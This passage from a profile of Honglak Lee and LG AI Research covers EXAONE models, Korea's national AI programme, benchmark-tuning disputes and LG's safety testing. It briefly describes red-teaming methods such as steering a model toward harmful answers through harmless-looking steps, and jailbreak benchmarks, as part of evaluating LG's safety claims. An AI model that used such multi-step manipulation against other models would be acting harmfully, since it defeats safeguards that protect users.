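Two other people at or near the debate did say what ought to happen, and their views could easily be mistaken for Lee's. One was George Cameron, co-founder of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. A photo caption by 강 (2026), in *대담 나누는 이홍락·조지 카메론*, describes him discussing Korea's path forward in AI with Lee at the event. 김 (2026), in *아티피셜 애널리시스 "한국 AI 강점, 오픈웨이트·제조업…AGI도 키워야"*, reported Cameron's argument that Korea should keep strengthening its AGI technology while it develops models for particular industries.

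The other was Kyunghoon Bae, the first head of LG AI Research, who had since become South Korea's deputy prime minister and science minister. *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"* (안, 2026) reports that Bae wrote on social media on 16 September that Korea could not risk slowing down. He argued that a country already ahead can moderate its pace, but that the situation is completely different for a country that is catching up. He wanted safety measures to speed up along with the technology. Lee's laboratory is also trying to catch up with American and Chinese rivals, so he may well agree with Bae, but his remarks at the event do not establish that he does.

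### Regulation and students

Lee Sedol called regulation a sensitive question and asked which Korean rules Honglak Lee would like to change. Honglak Lee named none, and said of his laboratory's research and development at the time, "I don't feel that regulations are a major bottleneck." He said the biggest constraint had been a shortage of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and he welcomed government help in obtaining them.

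Lee's answer is useful evidence against the idea that regulation was holding back LG's research, because he had been invited to raise any complaint. But he was not asked about rules for products already on sale, or about whether governments should restrict dangerous AI systems.

He was more worried about education. University students use tools such as ChatGPT almost like natives, he said, but if they rely on them heavily, they may put less effort into reflecting and developing their ability to think. As a student, he would struggle with a hard assignment for days and nights. That was inefficient, but it trained him to judge whether his writing expressed what he meant and how to improve it.

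Lee based this concern on his own experience and cited no studies. He did not want students to avoid AI. Earlier in the conversation, he suggested that they might benefit from difficult assignments on which they can use any tool and must aim for the best possible result. That suggestion is consistent with his concern if the assignments are too hard to complete by copying an AI's answer. He said people should practise criticising and improving what AI produces because "AI is still imperfect".

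He also expected a gap to open between people who use AI well and those who do not, and called this inevitable. In response, he proposed more training in how to use AI and combine its abilities. He expected AI to raise productivity, too, and to bring breakthroughs in disease, health and longevity.

### Timelines and catastrophic risk

None of these statements includes a date for AGI. When Lee Sedol asked about the target and timeline for LG's own AI, Honglak Lee described the laboratory's strategy but gave no date. A Korean-language news search and a web search for his name, 이홍락, also found no AGI date. The closest thing to a timeline under his name is in "A Definition of AGI", a paper he wrote with 32 other people, which calls a score of 100% unlikely within a year of October 2025.

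In these statements, Lee also gave no estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe and did not comment on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The dangers he discussed were cyberattacks, unspecified "model risks", weaker thinking skills and a wider gap between people. He may have addressed the missing topics elsewhere, because the two searches did not cover catastrophic risk, alignment or signatures on open letters, and nobody checked English-language sources for these or for an AGI date.

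## EXAONE, the national programme and responsible AI at LG

Lee has given no date for AGI, but his laboratory, LG AI Research, has the narrower goal of finishing an EXAONE model by January 2027 that performs at the level of the world's leading models.

### The models

EXAONE started large, shrank and then grew again, as the timeline in LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026) and LG's later releases show:

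| Model | Date | Parameters | Main change | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 1.0 | December 2021 | 300 billion | Two languages, text and images | LG companies first |
| EXAONE 3.0 | August 2024 | 7.8 billion | LG's first open-weight language model | Non-commercial |
| EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | 32 billion | Optional step-by-step reasoning | Non-commercial |
| K-EXAONE | January 2026 | 236 billion | Mixture of experts | Commercial, with limits |
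| K-EXAONE 2.0 | July 2026 | 750 billion | Three times the size | Apache 2.0 |
| K-EXAONE 2.5 | November 2026 | Built on 2.0 | Better at agent tasks | Free online service |

In *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026), Eunbi Choi, Kibong Choi and colleagues write that Korea was short of AI data centres and chips, so its developers concentrated on cheaper models with tens of billions of parameters (the weights that training adjusts). Government support gave LG the computing power for K-EXAONE. The report lists Lee and Woohyung Lim, the other co-head, as contributors but not core contributors.

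K-EXAONE is a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain 128 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. One more expert works on every token. Only about 23 billion of the 236 billion parameters are therefore active at a time, which makes training much cheaper. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six per active parameter per token, and K-EXAONE learned from 11 trillion tokens:

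$$6 \times (23 \times 10^{9}) \times (11 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.52 \times 10^{24}$$

This matches LG's published figure. With every parameter active, the same training would have taken about ten times as much computation.

The model learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. For each question it produced a group of *G* answers, and each answer received a reward *r*. LG compared every answer with the average of the others:

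$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

If one of four answers is right and earns a reward of 1, its advantage *A* is 1, and each wrong answer gets −1/3. Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. LG dropped questions where all the answers earned the same reward, because comparing them gives no guidance. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, K-EXAONE scored 92.8% with reasoning on and 44.6% with it off.

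For long web searches, K-EXAONE uses a helper that condenses the model's history into a short record every 50 steps. "A Definition of AGI" would class this as a workaround for missing long-term memory. Lee is a named contributor to both that paper and the K-EXAONE paper.

LG built K-EXAONE 2.0 by adding layers and width to the first model and training it further. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which is about half the size, scored higher on 19 of the 24 tests listed in *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, LG AI Research's public information page for the model. K-EXAONE 2.0 did best on safety and on finding details in long texts.

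LG reported that K-EXAONE 2.5 improved on K-EXAONE 2.0 by more than 70% in eight weeks, on a combined score from 24 measures, according to 황 (2026), in *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상*. LG had earlier given K-EXAONE 2.0 an average of 70.1 out of 100 on 24 tests (권 and 서, 2026, *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개*). The combined score can't be the same average, because a 70% rise would bring it to about 119, so LG must have used different tests or combined them differently. The individual scores are more informative. On SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, LG measured 59.2 for its model and 58.4 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese rival.

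LG has also loosened its licences. The K-EXAONE licence allowed commercial use, but distributing the model commercially required a separate agreement with LG, and the name of any modified version had to begin with "K-EXAONE". K-EXAONE 2.0 uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model.

### Expert AI

According to *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023), LG expected the first EXAONE to become a "specialist AI for the top 1% standard" in almost every field. At the September 2026 event where Lee discussed the pace of AI, Lim said that many general-purpose models already "generate excellent answers", but he argued that industry needs AI that can handle numerous variables and even the 1% of exceptional cases.

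Nam reports that EXAONE Discovery, a model for scientific research, screened 420,000 substances for LG Household & Health Care and in one day picked out ramsidil, which could help prevent hair loss. LG estimates that such a discovery usually takes 22 months, but this figure does not come from a side-by-side trial. Researchers still have to establish that ramsidil is safe and that it works on people.

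A system needs a broad range of abilities to get a high AGI Score, whereas Expert AI needs to solve a valuable problem better than existing methods do. EXAONE Discovery could therefore find a hundred useful substances and still get an AGI Score close to zero.

### The national programme

LG is nevertheless competing to build a general model. In August 2025, the South Korean government chose LG AI Research as one of five teams for its national foundation model programme, Asia Economy reported. The science ministry gives the teams computing power and data, and eliminates some at each evaluation. It eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in the first round, in January 2026. LG passed the second round in August, according to *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전"* (박, 2026). As of November, its remaining rivals were the start-up Upstage and the telecoms company SK Telecom, according to *LG AI연구원,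 엑사원·피지컬 AI 전문가 임원 발탁…인재 확보전 대응* (장, 2026).

Upstage chose to build a smaller model, Solar Open 2, which has 250 billion parameters, a third as many as K-EXAONE 2.0. By Upstage's own measurement, reported in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), it scores 86.8 on a test of Korean office work, up from 3.4 for its predecessor. That is about level with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is more than six times as large. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges government funding, including support from the programme's data track.

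LG's view of model size has changed. In September 2025 Lim told Asia Economy that the number of parameters would matter less than performance. In August 2026 he called a much larger model a necessary strategic choice, because small models alone could not close the gap with the big technology companies. He conceded that the improvement since the first round might look modest, and described the second-round model as a technical test on the way to the final one. Kim Yu-cheol, the laboratory's head of strategy, acknowledged at LG's September event that the model still trailed those companies' models in some respects.

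The January 2027 deadline also comes from Lim. He promised "frontier-level" performance without naming a test or a score, so LG will have some freedom to decide whether it has succeeded. Other companies will also have improved their models by then.

### The benchmark dispute

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines results from several tests into one number. 김 reported that it determined 25 of the 100 points in the first two rounds. An outside index appeals to a government because no contestant controls it. But the teams knew in advance which index would count, so they could tune their models to its tests without making the models much more useful.

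By mid-August 2026 this had become a public controversy over "benchmaxxing" in the programme. Artificial Analysis replied that it would keep updating its methods, and it has since added tasks closer to real office work, such as writing emails, preparing slides and analysing spreadsheets. New tests help because developers cannot tune a model to questions that do not yet exist, but they can start doing so once a test is known. Changing the tests also makes scores from different rounds harder to compare.

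In LG's own results, K-EXAONE, released in January 2026, scored 92.8% on AIME 2025 and later 92.2% on AIME 2026. The 2026 exam took place after the model's release, so the model had not simply memorised the 2025 answers. This result covers only one mathematics competition and does not settle whether any team tuned its model to the index.

### Lee and Cameron on Korea's position

Honglak Lee answered "around 7" when Lee Sedol asked him to rate Korea's AI on a scale where the United States is 10. Lee Sedol thought that was high. Honglak Lee, who had given the number off the cuff, replied that, leaving aside the United States and China, Korea was not far behind anyone. He thought the country had decent talent and data, and he expected the national programme to ease the GPU shortage over two or three years. George Cameron of Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI models, told the September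 event that Korean models had improved quickly but were still less intelligent than the best American and Chinese ones.

In the same LG AI Research conversation, Lee's case for domestic models was mainly about data. He said that if Korea did not build large models, it would have to rely on services such as ChatGPT and "would essentially be handing all our data over to foreign companies". Korea would then accumulate less data of its own and build fewer good models. He also wanted Korea's AI chipmakers to have domestic demand.

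The concern about sending data abroad is a strong argument against foreign online services but a much weaker one against foreign open-weight models, because a Korean company can run Qwen3.5 on its own computers and keep its data there. A Korean model is also not necessarily better on Korean subjects. Qwen3.5 scored 77.4 on KMMLU-Pro, a test of Korean professional knowledge, while K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 69.1. The better reasons for a domestic model are that foreign companies might stop releasing their weights, and that Korea would lose the skill of building large models if nobody there practised it. In a related argument, Lim told Asia Economy that Korea should not depend on others for AI because it affects shared norms and national culture.

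Cameron agreed that Korean companies should start with their strengths, especially advanced manufacturing. He added that a local model may suit a Korean company's regulations and data better even if its general scores are lower. He also wanted Korea to pursue AGI, because he thought models need general intelligence to solve problems in manufacturing and science. This is plausible for agents that must plan, write code and deal with surprises, but less so for a model that inspects photographs of components for defects, which can do its job without broad knowledge.

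### Responsible AI: what LG measures

In the 2025 interview with LG AI Research that followed his appointment, Lee said the laboratory would strive to "ensure transparency and accountability from the earliest stages of technology development", but he set no target by which anyone could check this. The foreword to the February 2026 accountability report contains a stronger statement, that LG's commitment to safety and trust is "unconditional". Because Lee and Lim both signed the foreword, it is the laboratory's position and not evidence of Lee's personal view.

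LG's AI ethics principles date from August 2022 and cover five values: humanity, fairness, safety, accountability and transparency. LG AI Research has published a report on them every year since January 2024. It described the first as a "voluntary effort" in *"Accountability Report on AI Ethics" Released, Highlighting a Year of Progress*.

LG applies the principles mainly through an ethical impact assessment. Each project team looks for possible harms, proposes remedies, gives each a priority and a deadline, and checks at the end whether it has carried them out. In 2024 the teams found 229 risks in 70 projects, according to Asia Economy's *LG Presents AI Technology Enhancing Data Reliability at 'Paris AI Summit'*. In 2025 they found 219 in about 60 projects and carried out 82% of the remedies, up from 81% in 2024.

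These numbers are good evidence that LG does the work, but weak evidence of how much safer its products are. Most of the risks concerned data, such as unrepresentative samples or unclear copyright. Failing to define a product's users counts as one risk, just as a dangerous fault would. LG breaks down the completion rate by type of risk, not by priority, so the unfinished 18% could be trivial or serious.

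As part of LG's work on copyright, its agent EXAONE Nexus traced the origins of 2,852 public datasets. All of them had labels that seemed to permit commercial use, but LG judged only 605, or 21%, safe for commercial training. In LG's comparison, the agent was 81% accurate at tracing origins and human lawyers were 64% accurate, though lawyers still make the final decision.

For its language models, LG listed 226 risks in four groups (universal human values, social safety, Korean sensitivity and future risk) and wrote ten test cases for each risk. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini marks each response as safe or unsafe, and the score on this test, called KGC-Safety, is the percentage marked safe. EXAONE 4.0 scored 58.0%, K-EXAONE 96.1% and K-EXAONE 2.0 99.8%. Out of 2,260 cases, that is about 950, 90 and five unsafe responses respectively. With reasoning switched off, K-EXAONE's score dropped to 88.4%,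 or roughly three times as many unsafe responses.

The test is not independent, although LG calls it "independent validation". LG wrote the list of risks, used it to attack its own models, trained them on the weaknesses it found, and built the test from the same list. Results on other tests are less favourable. On WildJailbreak, a public set of harmful prompts, K-EXAONE scored 89.9%, well above EXAONE 4.0 (62.8%) but below OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (98.2%). On ROK-Fortress, which LG AI Research describes as a test of geopolitically sensitive situations, K-EXAONE scored only 60.9%, while K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 89.5%.

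The meaning of "safe" is also partly specific to South Korea. Sixty of the 226 risks belong to the Korean group, which covers discrimination against North Korean defectors, distortions of history, and propaganda that violates South Korea's National Security Act. A high score therefore reflects compliance with Korean law on political speech as well as protection from harm.

### Outside testing, thresholds and the law

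LG says its own staff and outside specialists attack its models to find weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. Its account lists the techniques, such as leading a model towards a harmful answer over several harmless-looking steps, but does not name the outside testers or give their success rate. LG's certification record is not much of an outside check either. LG Electronics' home hub earned an AI ethics certificate under an IEEE scheme, but LG AI Research was the authorised assessor. The IEEE Standards Association's *LG AI Research's 2025 Ethical Priorities* praises the 2025 report, but the association is LG's partner in that scheme.

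Some AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Neither the *K-EXAONE Technical Report* nor the information page for K-EXAONE 2.0 contains one. They report no tests of whether the models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they give no threshold at which LG would withhold a release. LG's list of risks includes loss of control over AI, but KGC-Safety tests only what a model writes in response to a prompt, not what an agent could do with tools.

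The law requires little more at this scale. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to tell users when a product relies on generative AI. It also requires developers of the very largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The implementing decree set the threshold for that second duty at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, and K-EXAONE used about 1.5% of that. By the same rule of thumb as before, a model with K-EXAONE 2.0's 37 billion active parameters would have to train on about 450 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, some 40 times as many as K-EXAONE did. Partly in response to the Act, LG has promised to reorganise its impact assessments by level of risk, starting in 2026.

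The move to a more open licence removed one safeguard. K-EXAONE's licence banned harmful uses, including disinformation and harassment, and LG could end the agreement with anyone who broke it. K-EXAONE 2.0 uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such ban. The model's page still tells users not to engage in malicious activities, but LG can no longer use the licence to stop them.
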